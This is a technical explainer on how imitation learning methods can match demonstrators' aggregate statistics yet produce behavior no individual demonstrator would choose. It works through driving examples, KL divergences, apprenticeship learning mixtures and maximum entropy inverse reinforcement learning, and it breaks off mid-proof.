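# When imitation that matches demonstration statistics produces behavior no demonstrator would choose

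## What does it mean to match a demonstrator's statistics?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent from examples of behavior rather than from a stated goal. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a rule for choosing actions by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise. In practice, an algorithm fits the rule to a record of those agents doing the task. The approach suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. Driving was among the first such tasks. In ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the late 1980s, a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the field's early successes and AlphaGo, whose Go-playing network was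 first trained on human games, among the later ones. Language models are also first trained by imitation, to predict text that people wrote.

Most of these methods fit a statistic of the whole collection of demonstrations, such as an average, a table of frequencies or a probability distribution, rather than copying any single demonstration. A policy can match that statistic exactly and still behave in a way that no demonstrator did.

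### One road and one tree

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a road that leads straight to a tree. In a large set of recorded drives, half the drivers steer around the tree on the left and half on the right, and nothing on the road or in the car indicates which way a driver will go. This example can be used to explain most of the vocabulary.

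A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, heading and speed. An action is what the driver does in that state, such as steering left. A trajectory is one run of states and actions from start to end. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a Markov policy, those probabilities depend only on the present state. The demonstrator is the person or policy whose recorded behavior the imitator copies; technical papers usually say "expert".

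Left and right are two modes, or distinct ways of doing the task. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines modes by dividing the demonstrated actions in a given state into a finite number of sets, with a gap of positive width between any two. Each set is a mode. The number of modes can change from state to state; for example, there are two in front of the tree and one on the open road. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) calls a state where demonstrations split in this way a "decision point". Datres and colleagues found little of this splitting in the standard robot simulation benchmarks.

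The population of drivers behaves like a coin toss, even though each driver may have a fixed habit. These habits matter because the recorded state seldom includes them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that human demonstrators are inevitably non-Markovian because they draw on what they did earlier, on preferences and on other information that the recording leaves out.

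### Four statistics, from coarse to fine

The coarsest target in common use is the vector of feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

φ is a list of features a designer has chosen, such as speed or distance from the verge, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The formula gives the average discounted total of each feature over a run.

Apprenticeship learning, the family of methods that match μ, rests on an argument about reward that Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the demonstrator pursues a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ that we don't know. Expected reward is then θ·μ, so any policy with the demonstrator's μ earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. The argument guarantees nothing else about the policy. Take a single feature,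 the side on which the car passes, with −1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for straight ahead. The drivers average 0, and so does a car that drives into the trunk. A second feature that counts collisions would distinguish the crash, but the designer has to think of including it. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that apprenticeship methods generally fail to recover demonstrator-like behavior unless the designer has chosen the features with great care.

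The occupancy measure dispenses with chosen features and counts everything:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The occupancy measure ρ records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, without regard to order. It determines the feature expectations μ, which are the sum of ρ(s, a) φ(s, a) over all states and actions, but many different occupancy measures share the same μ. Matching ρ rules out the car that hits the tree, because that car takes an action in front of the trunk that drivers never take. Adversarial imitation methods match ρ by training a classifier to tell the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the imitator's, then using reinforcement learning to adjust the policy until the classifier can no longer separate them.

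Behavior cloning, the simplest and most widely used family, aims at the action probabilities π(a | s) in each state. It treats the record as a supervised learning problem and minimizes

−E[ ln π(a | s) ]

over the recorded pairs. In words, whenever the imitator finds itself where a demonstrator was, it should act as demonstrators did there, in the same proportions.

In theory, the occupancy measure and the action probabilities carry the same information about a Markov policy. Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem that every valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one such policy, which can be recovered by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for the state s. The two objectives differ when the match is only approximate. Behavior cloning evaluates the policy in states that demonstrators visited. If a small steering error puts the car on the verge, the time it then spends there adds nothing to the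 training loss, whereas a method that matches occupancy penalizes it. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested this on simulated control tasks and attributed most of the adversarial methods' advantage to their matching of the visited states.

The finest target is the distribution over complete trajectories:

p(τ) = P(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

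This is the probability that a run produces the whole sequence τ, in order. The extra information comes from the policy term, which now conditions on the history as well as the current state.

Suppose there is a second tree further down the road, and the lane between the trees brings every car back to the middle. Drivers who went left at the first tree go left again, and those who went right go right again. Half the recorded trajectories are therefore left-left and half are right-right. A Markov policy that has learned the correct probabilities steers left half the time at each tree, so it produces left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right a quarter of the time each. Its occupancy measure matches the drivers' exactly, but half of its runs follow a path that no driver took.

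The f-divergences are a broad class of measures of the difference between two distributions. Ke and colleagues proved that any f-divergence between two trajectory distributions is at least as large as the same divergence between the corresponding average state-action distributions. If the trajectory distributions match, the state-action frequencies must therefore match too, but the converse is false, as the two trees show.

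Methods that fit a distribution over entire movements have this finest target, and Osa and colleagues describe several that use maximum likelihood. A policy has the same target if its action probabilities depend on enough of the past. A language model meets this condition as far back as its context reaches. Its state is the text so far, so multiplying correct probabilities for every next word would give correct probabilities for whole texts.

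Osa and colleagues also qualify the ranking, which holds only for features that add up step by step. They allow features of a whole trajectory too, and consider them necessary for matching behavior over a long horizon because state-action frequencies describe only the short term. "Passed both trees on the same side" is such a feature. It averages 1 for the drivers and one half for the Markov policy, a difference that a complete table of state-action frequencies misses.

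### Forward and reverse KL

An imitator seldom matches anything exactly, and training needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q:

KL(p || q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric. Let p be the demonstrator's distribution and q the imitator's. Forward KL, KL(p || q), averages over what demonstrators do and penalizes the imitator for leaving any of it out. Reverse KL, KL(q || p), averages over what the imitator does and penalizes it for doing things demonstrators do not.

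In the single-tree example, suppose one driver in fifty goes straight, which keeps the sums finite. The demonstrators' probabilities for left, straight and right are then 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Suppose also that the imitator's design permits only two policies. One almost always goes left. The other spreads its probability over all three actions, with the most on going straight, much like a bell curve.

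| Imitator's probabilities (left, straight, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 nats | 0.63 nats |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.42 nats | 0.90 nats |

The forward KL for the committed policy is 0.49 ln(0.49/0.98) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01), or −0.340 + 0.014 + 1.907. The large last term comes from the right turn, which this policy neglects. The reverse KL for the spread-out policy is 0.60 ln(0.30/0.49) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.02), or −0.294 + 1.198, where the large term comes from driving straight ahead. Minimizing forward KL selects the spread-out policy, which hits the tree on two runs in five, while minimizing reverse KL selects the committed policy, which goes left.

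Reverse KL is infinite if the imitator sometimes goes straight when no driver ever did, and forward KL is infinite if the imitator never goes right although some drivers did. An imitator that can copy the three probabilities exactly has zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only when something prevents an exact match.

The example adapts one from Ke and colleagues, who also used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center square. They enumerated every available policy and computed the divergences exactly. The best policy under reverse KL kept to one demonstrated way, while the best under forward KL fell between the ways. Forward KL is also called "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking" in sources including the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Osa and colleagues call them the moment projection and the information projection,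 respectively.

Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL between action probabilities, averaged over the states that demonstrators visit. Adversarial imitation methods compare occupancy measures, and the divergence they minimize varies. The best-known method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, according to both Ke and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues. A later method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), minimizes reverse KL. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) instead writes GAIL's objective as reverse KL, but the reward it derives from that objective is the one that Ghasemipour and colleagues assign to AIRL. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, while KL-regularized reinforcement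 learning minimizes reverse KL.

A divergence's value depends on which statistic it compares as well as on its direction. On the road with two trees, the Markov policy's action probabilities equal the population's at either tree, so both the forward and reverse KL between action probabilities are zero. Between trajectory distributions, the forward KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the policy gives each route the drivers take half the probability it has in the population. The reverse KL is infinite, because the policy sometimes changes sides between the trees and the drivers never do. A method that minimizes reverse KL between state-action frequencies would still measure a divergence of zero for this policy.

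### Behavior that no demonstrator would choose

Let each demonstrator i have a distribution pᵢ over trajectories, and let K be a kind of trajectory, such as all runs that change sides between the two trees. We say that no demonstrator would choose K if pᵢ(K) is negligible for every i. The imitator fails when it matches the population's statistic but still gives such a K substantial probability. The definition uses kinds of trajectory because any single long run, like any single page of text, has a tiny probability even under the person who produced it.

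The standard of comparison here is the individual demonstrator, but K is also negligible for the population, because the population's trajectory distribution is a weighted average of the pᵢ. An imitator that matched this distribution could not fail in this way. Zeng and colleagues make the corresponding argument about jerky motion. If every demonstration is smooth, a perfect learner that sees at least as much history as the demonstrator gives jerky trajectories zero probability, however many modes the data contain. Such failures require an imitator that either matches a statistic other than the full trajectory distribution or falls short of its target.

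The definition also allows an imitator to pass both trees on the left today and both on the right tomorrow, even though no driver alternates between days. It allows this because some driver would have made each run.

Three better-known problems can produce similar behavior. The first is ordinary error, where the policy gets its statistic wrong because it had too little data or training, and more of either fixes it. But the side-changing policy on the road with two trees already has the right probability in every state, so more recordings of the same kind would not change it.

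A cloned policy drifts when it makes a small mistake, lands in a state that no demonstration covers, acts badly there for lack of data and moves further off. Researchers call this covariate shift or compounding error, and a standard remedy, DAgger, collects the demonstrator's correct actions in the states the learner reaches. The side-changing car fails differently, because every state it visits and every action it takes there is common in the data, and only the combination is unfamiliar. Zeng and colleagues compared compounding error with the effect of a demonstrator's hidden memory on a simulated furniture-assembly task, where they could replace the demonstrator with one that had no hidden memory. That replacement changed the best length of time for the robot to act before observing again far more than measures against compounding error did. Both causes mattered, so both may well contribute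 to a failure on a real robot.

Copying bad demonstrators is nearly the reverse of this problem. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that suboptimal experts put errors into the data and that a learner may reproduce them. In that case, the demonstrator was reasonably likely to produce the unwanted trajectory, so the learner has imitated them successfully. The remedy is to trust that demonstrator less, which would not help a policy whose demonstrators all drive well.

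Four kinds of failure recur within this definition. One is averaging, which produces an action that lies between two modes and belongs to neither, such as the steering angle halfway between left and right. An imitator that minimizes squared error in the angle fails this way because it matches only the mean action in each state, and the mean here points at the tree trunk. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of people picking up a cup by the handle or by the rim, where the average of the two grasps may not hold the cup.

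Dithering means choosing between modes again at every step, so the policy never carries a plan through. A policy that doesn't average modes can still dither. *Physical AI* warns that a robot that can represent several strategies may still switch between them mid-execution, and Yang describes the same weakness in policies that resample their route around an obstacle at every step. The opposite is commitment, which means choosing one mode and keeping to it for as long as a demonstrator would.

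Another failure occurs when later training exploits behavior that the imitator cannot rule out. A finite record omits most of what people might do, and it doesn't show whether they would never do something or just didn't do it while being recorded. Ho and Ermon gave up exact occupancy matching because, in a large environment, it would forbid every state-action pair that the sample happened to miss. It is reasonable for an imitator to leave such behavior some probability. But if a later stage of training optimizes for reward, it can find that behavior and make it common, which is the difficulty with KL-regularized fine-tuning.

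A policy can mix extremes when it only has to match an average, the coarsest statistic. Suppose that every driver clears the tree by about one meter. A policy that swings out two meters on half of its runs and scrapes the bark on the other half has the same average clearance, but no driver would do either. Apprenticeship learning can return policies like this even when it works as designed.

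## Why does matching average features lead to random mixtures of policies?

Apprenticeship learning by feature matching began as a way to avoid writing down a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a competent driver trades off many considerations, such as following distance, speed and choice of lane, but could not say how much weight each should get. Their method needs only a list of the considerations and some recorded driving. It produces a set of policies and, if nobody wants to choose among them, a random mixture of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents feature matching as a way around the ambiguity of reward.

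### Equal averages give equal value

Abbeel and Ng describe each state s by k features, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where the learner knows φ but not w, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The demonstrator may pursue this reward badly. Since a policy's value is w·μ(π), equal feature expectations give equal value, and an approximate match gives approximately equal value. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. The difference in value is at most

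|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The bound is the same for every permitted w.

In practice, the learner estimates μ_E by averaging feature totals over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng proved that (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. This number grows slightly faster than linearly in k, the number of features, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

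### The loop and the coin

A learner can't choose feature expectations directly. What it can do is pick a reward and run reinforcement learning on it, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works by proposing rewards:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
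3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the set and go back to step 2.

In this max-margin version, step 2 is the same quadratic program that a support vector machine solves, here to separate μ_E from the feature expectations found so far. The projection version avoids the quadratic program by keeping a weighted average of those feature expectations, μ̄. Each round, it sets w = μ_E − μ̄, computes the optimal policy for that reward, and moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. Both versions stop after O((k / ((1−γ)²ε²)) ln(k / ((1−γ)ε))) rounds.

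When the loop stops, it's possible that no policy in the set matches the demonstrator. The guarantee at this point is weaker: for every permitted w, at least one policy in the set earns no less than the demonstrator minus ε, but which policy that is depends on w. A last quadratic program therefore finds probabilities λᵢ that minimize

‖μ_E − Σᵢ λᵢ μ(πᵢ)‖

and the agent follows policy πᵢ with probability λᵢ. Because expectations are linear, the feature expectations of this mixed policy are exactly Σᵢ λᵢ μ(πᵢ), which lie within ε of μ_E.

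Abbeel and Ng specify that the agent picks a policy at random once, at the start of a trajectory, rather than at every step. Each run therefore follows a single policy from start to finish. An agent that switched between two policies along the way would reach states that neither policy reaches alone, and its feature averages could then be almost anything. An older theorem converts any mixed policy into a Markov policy with the same feature expectations, but the converted policy randomizes its actions in each state.

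*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) matches features in another way, by making a random choice at each step. The policy keeps a target for the features it still has to collect and revises it after each choice, so that the average over runs matches the original target. It needs this memory because a chance event can put the agent in a state from which it can't reach the original target.

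### Why every policy in the set is extreme

A policy's feature expectations can be treated as a point in k-dimensional space. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, describe the attainable points as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners all correspond to deterministic policies. The reinforcement learning step maximizes w·μ over this solid. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so each round of the loop adds a corner (if several policies tie, at least one of them is at a corner). Each policy in the set is therefore optimal for one fixed set of weights, and it behaves moderately only where those weights make moderation optimal.

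The μ_E of a demonstrator who balances several considerations, or who makes mistakes, usually lies inside the solid, so it can equal a weighted average of corners but not any single corner. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure that approaches a point in a convex set by adding one corner at a time. Their variant also removes weight from corners that no longer help, which cuts the number of rounds to order ln(1/ε), but it still returns a mixture.

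The need to mix comes from the loop. A single moderate policy with the right averages may well exist, but the loop doesn't produce it because no linear reward makes it better than every other policy. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) avoids the final mixing step by training one stochastic neural network policy directly to reduce the distance ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖. That objective still gives the same score to a moderate policy and a mix of two extremes with the same average.

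### A driver who keeps to 60

Suppose a car can hold any speed from 30 to 90 for a whole trip, and the demonstrator always drives at 60. Speed is the only feature, and its average is per step and unscaled to keep the numbers readable. The projection loop starts with a policy that drives at 30. The demonstrator's average is higher, so the first reward increases with speed, and the optimal policy for it drives at 90. The line from 30 to 90 passes through 60, so the distance to the demonstrator is now zero and the loop stops. Since 60 is the midpoint, each policy gets probability one half. The apprentice makes half its trips at 30 and half at 90, and never drives at 60.

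If the reward is linear in the features, the mixture earns the same average reward as the driver. For example, if the driver's reward is wv, both average 60w. One of the two policies would do better than the driver, the one with v = 90 if w is positive and the one with v = 30 if w is negative. The learner doesn't know the sign of w, but the mixture matches the driver's average reward either way.

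This defense concerns expected reward only. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the return of a policy as a random variable, and on that view the two drivers differ even under a linear reward: the demonstrator always earns 60w, while the mixture earns 30w or 90w. The defense also fails if the reward isn't linear. Suppose that the driver's reward is

R(v) = −(v − 60)² / 900

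The demonstrator scores 0. Driving at 30 or at 90 scores −1, so the mixture also scores −1, the lowest score in this range. Abbeel and Ng bound the loss from a nonlinear reward in proportion to the largest error of a linear approximation. The best linear approximation to this reward is the constant −½, which is off by at most ½. The mixture scores 1 less than the demonstrator, which is twice that error and within the bound, so the bound does not rule out the worst score in the range.

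Adding v² as a second feature fixes the problem. The reward expands to −v²/900 + 120v/900 − 4, which is linear in v and v² apart from a constant. The demonstrator's average v² is 3,600, while the mixture's is (900 + 8,100)/2 = 4,500. The gap of 900 is the variance of the mixture's speed. A policy that matches both averages must have no variance, so the demonstrator is now a corner of the set of achievable feature averages. The loop now continues after it has found 30 and 90. Its next reward scores those two speeds equally and penalizes v², so it peaks halfway between them. The third policy therefore drives at 60, and the projection step moves all the weight onto it.

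Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) state the more general result in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*that an imitator that matches all quadratic averages performs as well as the demonstrator under any quadratic cost. Abbeel and Ng mention the limiting case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, which makes every reward linear in the features. With fewer features, the designer has to know in advance that steadiness matters to the driver.

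An average speed of 60 could also have come from a population in which half the drivers do 30 and half do 90, and then the mixture would reproduce the population accurately. Feature expectations are the same in both cases, but the individual trajectories differ. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) group trajectories by apparent intention while fitting the rewards. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory came from each intention and refitting each intention's reward to the trajectories it probably produced.

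Acting on the result carries a different risk, because the apprentice may compromise between intentions. When a new driver's first moves leave the intention uncertain, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues have the apprentice maximize the probability-weighted average of the rewards. If two equally likely rewards for driving at speed v were −(v − 30)² and −(v − 90)², their average would peak at 60, a speed that neither kind of driver wants.

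### Two experiments in which nobody ran the mixture

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square regions with one feature per region. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They compared their algorithm with three simpler imitators:

- "Mimic the expert" repeats the demonstrator's action in any state the demonstrator visited and acts at random elsewhere.
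- The stochastic baseline uses one set of action probabilities for each region, equal to the demonstrator's frequencies there.
- The majority-vote baseline always takes the demonstrator's most common action in the region.

Apprenticeship learning came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The stochastic and majority-vote baselines beat mimicry at first because they generalize across a region. But they never reached the demonstrator's level, because one rule per region is too crude to express a good route.

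The comparison favors apprenticeship learning in two ways. The experimenters made the true reward linear in the features, and they scored the method by the value of the best policy in the returned set, which they could identify because they knew the reward. An agent that picked a policy at random from the mixture would have earned the demonstrator's value on average, with some trips better and some worse.

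The other experiment used a simulated highway. The car travelled at 25 meters per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could use any of three lanes or the verge on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style on 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. The table gives the share of time in each condition, first for the demonstrator, then for the learned policy. Time on the left verge was zero or almost zero throughout.

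| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
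| Right verge, returning to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. Here too they picked one of the policies the algorithm had found by inspection, instead of randomizing among them. Each chosen policy is a single corner, optimal for a set of weights that they list. The match is loosest for the nasty driver, who divided the time almost equally between the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spent nearly twice as long in the right lane as in the middle.

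Inspecting the policies is a legitimate way to use the algorithm, and it takes little work. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them, so a person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies, or 16 for the highway. At least one of them must do about as well as the demonstrator, because the value of a mixture can't exceed the value of its best component. A person can also reject a policy for reasons the features don't capture.

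But it can't supply a policy that the loop never found. For the driver who keeps to 60, the person would have two policies to examine, one at 30 and one at 90. The guarantee would still hold for one of them under any linear reward, but neither drives like the demonstrator. The highway styles suited the method better because most of them were extreme.

### A game that can beat the demonstrator

Matching means that the apprentice does almost as well as the demonstrator and also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit. They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of any feature is better, and they restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Learning then becomes a zero-sum game between an apprentice who chooses a mixed policy ψ and an opponent who chooses the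 reward:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The game value v* is never negative. If the opponent fixes a reward first, the apprentice can reply with the optimal policy for that reward, which does at least as well as the demonstrator, and by the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the value. If v* is positive, the apprentice outperforms the demonstrator under every permitted reward.

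Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), plays this game for T rounds. In each round it computes the optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. The output is again a random mixture of extreme policies, with one of the T policies drawn uniformly at the start.

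The projection algorithm and MWAL were tested in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, and another drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm reproduced the fast driver's 1.1 collisions per second, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5. The projection algorithm also reproduced the slow driver's 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second, while MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events. MWAL did the same with no demonstrator, so it had learned nothing from the slow driver and relied on the signs of the features.

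The demonstrator would not have chosen this behavior. The difference is intended, but whether it is an improvement depends on each feature having the right sign. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once with each sign, but Syed and Schapire note that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and brings back mimicry. For the driver who keeps to 60, counting speed as good produces a car that always does 90. Including speed with both signs brings back the requirement that it average 60, which a mixture of 30 and 90 satisfies.

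### The least committed distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching is ambiguous. When the demonstrator is less than optimal, many mixtures of policies match the demonstrator's average features, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among them. For example, an apprentice can average a speed of 60 by mixing 30 and 90 equally, by mixing 50 and 70 equally, or by driving at 60 on every trip. Which mixture it gets depends on where the loop happened to start and which corners it visited.

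Their answer applies the principle of maximum entropy to whole paths. Among all distributions P over paths ζ that match the demonstrated feature counts f̃, it selects the one with the highest entropy:

maximize −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Give the feature constraints multipliers θ and the total-probability constraint a multiplier η. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

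−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e. The same θ also maximizes the likelihood of the recorded paths, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. Training stops when the two agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about linear rewards carries over.

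Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show why they put the distribution over paths rather than actions. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. Route 3 separates from the others at A, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and separate later. A model that assigns probabilities to actions according to the best reward still attainable gives the two first moves equal probability, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third. The action-based probabilities differ only because of where the routes fork, and they change for the trip back from B to A.

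Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The figure was 77.7% for the best action-based variant, 75.3% for maximum margin planning (a method for finding a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal), and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The maximum-entropy prediction matched at least 90% of the route for 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.8% for the best action-based variant.

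These gains are statistically significant but modest, and they didn't carry over to every setting. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid with trajectories of at most 60 steps, and maximum entropy performed relatively poorly. They suggest that it suits much longer demonstrations.

### When the environment is random too

The path formula assumes that the agent's actions determine the path. When outcomes also depend on chance, Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, one for the uncertainty of the agent's choices and one for the uncertainty of the environment's responses. Maximizing the total therefore favors actions with unpredictable outcomes. Their example is a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. The path formula works as if the agent could choose the lucky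 outcome by giving up ln 2 in reward, so the model may take the shortcut even though a safe road has a higher expected return.

Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, counts only the uncertainty of the choices, with each choice conditioned on what the agent has seen by then. The solution has the form of a planning calculation that runs backward from the end:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

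V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives ordinary value iteration, which finds an optimal policy. The softened version keeps every action possible and makes better ones exponentially more likely.

In the three-route example, the fork between routes 1 and 2 has a value of r + ln 2, where r is the reward still to come on either route and ln 2 reflects the two routes available. The agent first moves toward that fork with probability two thirds, then chooses either route with equal probability. Each route again has probability one third, although the agent now chooses randomly at each junction. The two kinds of maximum entropy agree in this way in deterministic environments.

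### Is the randomness for predicting or for acting?

Ziebart and colleagues describe the maximum-entropy distribution as "no more committed" to any path than the matching constraint requires. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the same property as "being as random as possible otherwise". This property determines which distribution to choose, but not whether an agent should act by sampling from it.

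In the speed example, suppose the possible speeds are 30, 60 and 90, and average speed is again the only feature. The maximum-entropy distribution that averages 60 gives each speed a probability of one third. Its expected reward under −(v − 60)²/900 is −⅔, better than the −1 of the half-and-half mixture, but a car that samples from it still makes two trips in three at a speed the demonstrator never used. The choice of mixture is no longer arbitrary, but the car's behavior is still random.

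The main formal argument for the maximum causal entropy distribution concerns forecasting. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that it minimizes the worst-case log-loss of a forecaster predicting the demonstrator's actions when an adversary picks the true behavior from any that match the feature averages. A forecaster who knows only that speeds average 60 should therefore spread probability over many possible speeds. But if a driver samples actions from that forecast, the forecaster's uncertainty becomes random variation in how the driver behaves.

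Sampling still has some justification, because the guarantee of matched features applies to the whole distribution rather than its most likely path, and some demonstrators do vary their behavior. But Gleave and Toyer explain the entropy term as a way to model a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. An imitator that samples from such a model makes mistakes at the same rate by design.

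The experiments mostly avoided sampling. The route comparisons on the taxi data used the single most likely path. Mainly for speed, Ziebart and colleagues also limited the model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which kept most circular routes out of the distribution.

In their 2010 work, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey learned a cost function from five noisy demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter, each 100 steps long. They then flew the helicopter with the optimal controller for that cost instead of drawing actions from the learned distribution. Under the true cost, the controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal.

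That success depended on the features. The helicopter's cost was quadratic and the model matched averages of quadratic features, so optimizing the learned cost led to steady hovering. With speed as the only feature, the same procedure again produces an extreme policy. If the recorded average were 61 instead of 60, the learned weight on speed would be slightly positive, and the optimal policy would drive at 90 on every trip.

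## Can a policy match every state-action frequency and still follow no plan?

The mixture of trips at 30 and trips at 90 matches a driver who keeps to 60 only because an average doesn't record the individual speeds. An occupancy measure would show the difference. But an occupancy measure ignores the order of steps, so a policy can match it exactly and still reverse direction every second step on average.

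### The occupancy theorem

Take any way of behaving, including one that draws a policy at random at the start of each run or relies on memory. Let ρ(s, a) be its occupancy measure, and let ρ(s) be the sum of ρ(s, a) over all actions, which is the discounted number of visits to s. Then the Markov policy

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s)

has the same occupancy measure. The proof counts visits. Each visit to s either starts a run or follows a visit to some state s′, so

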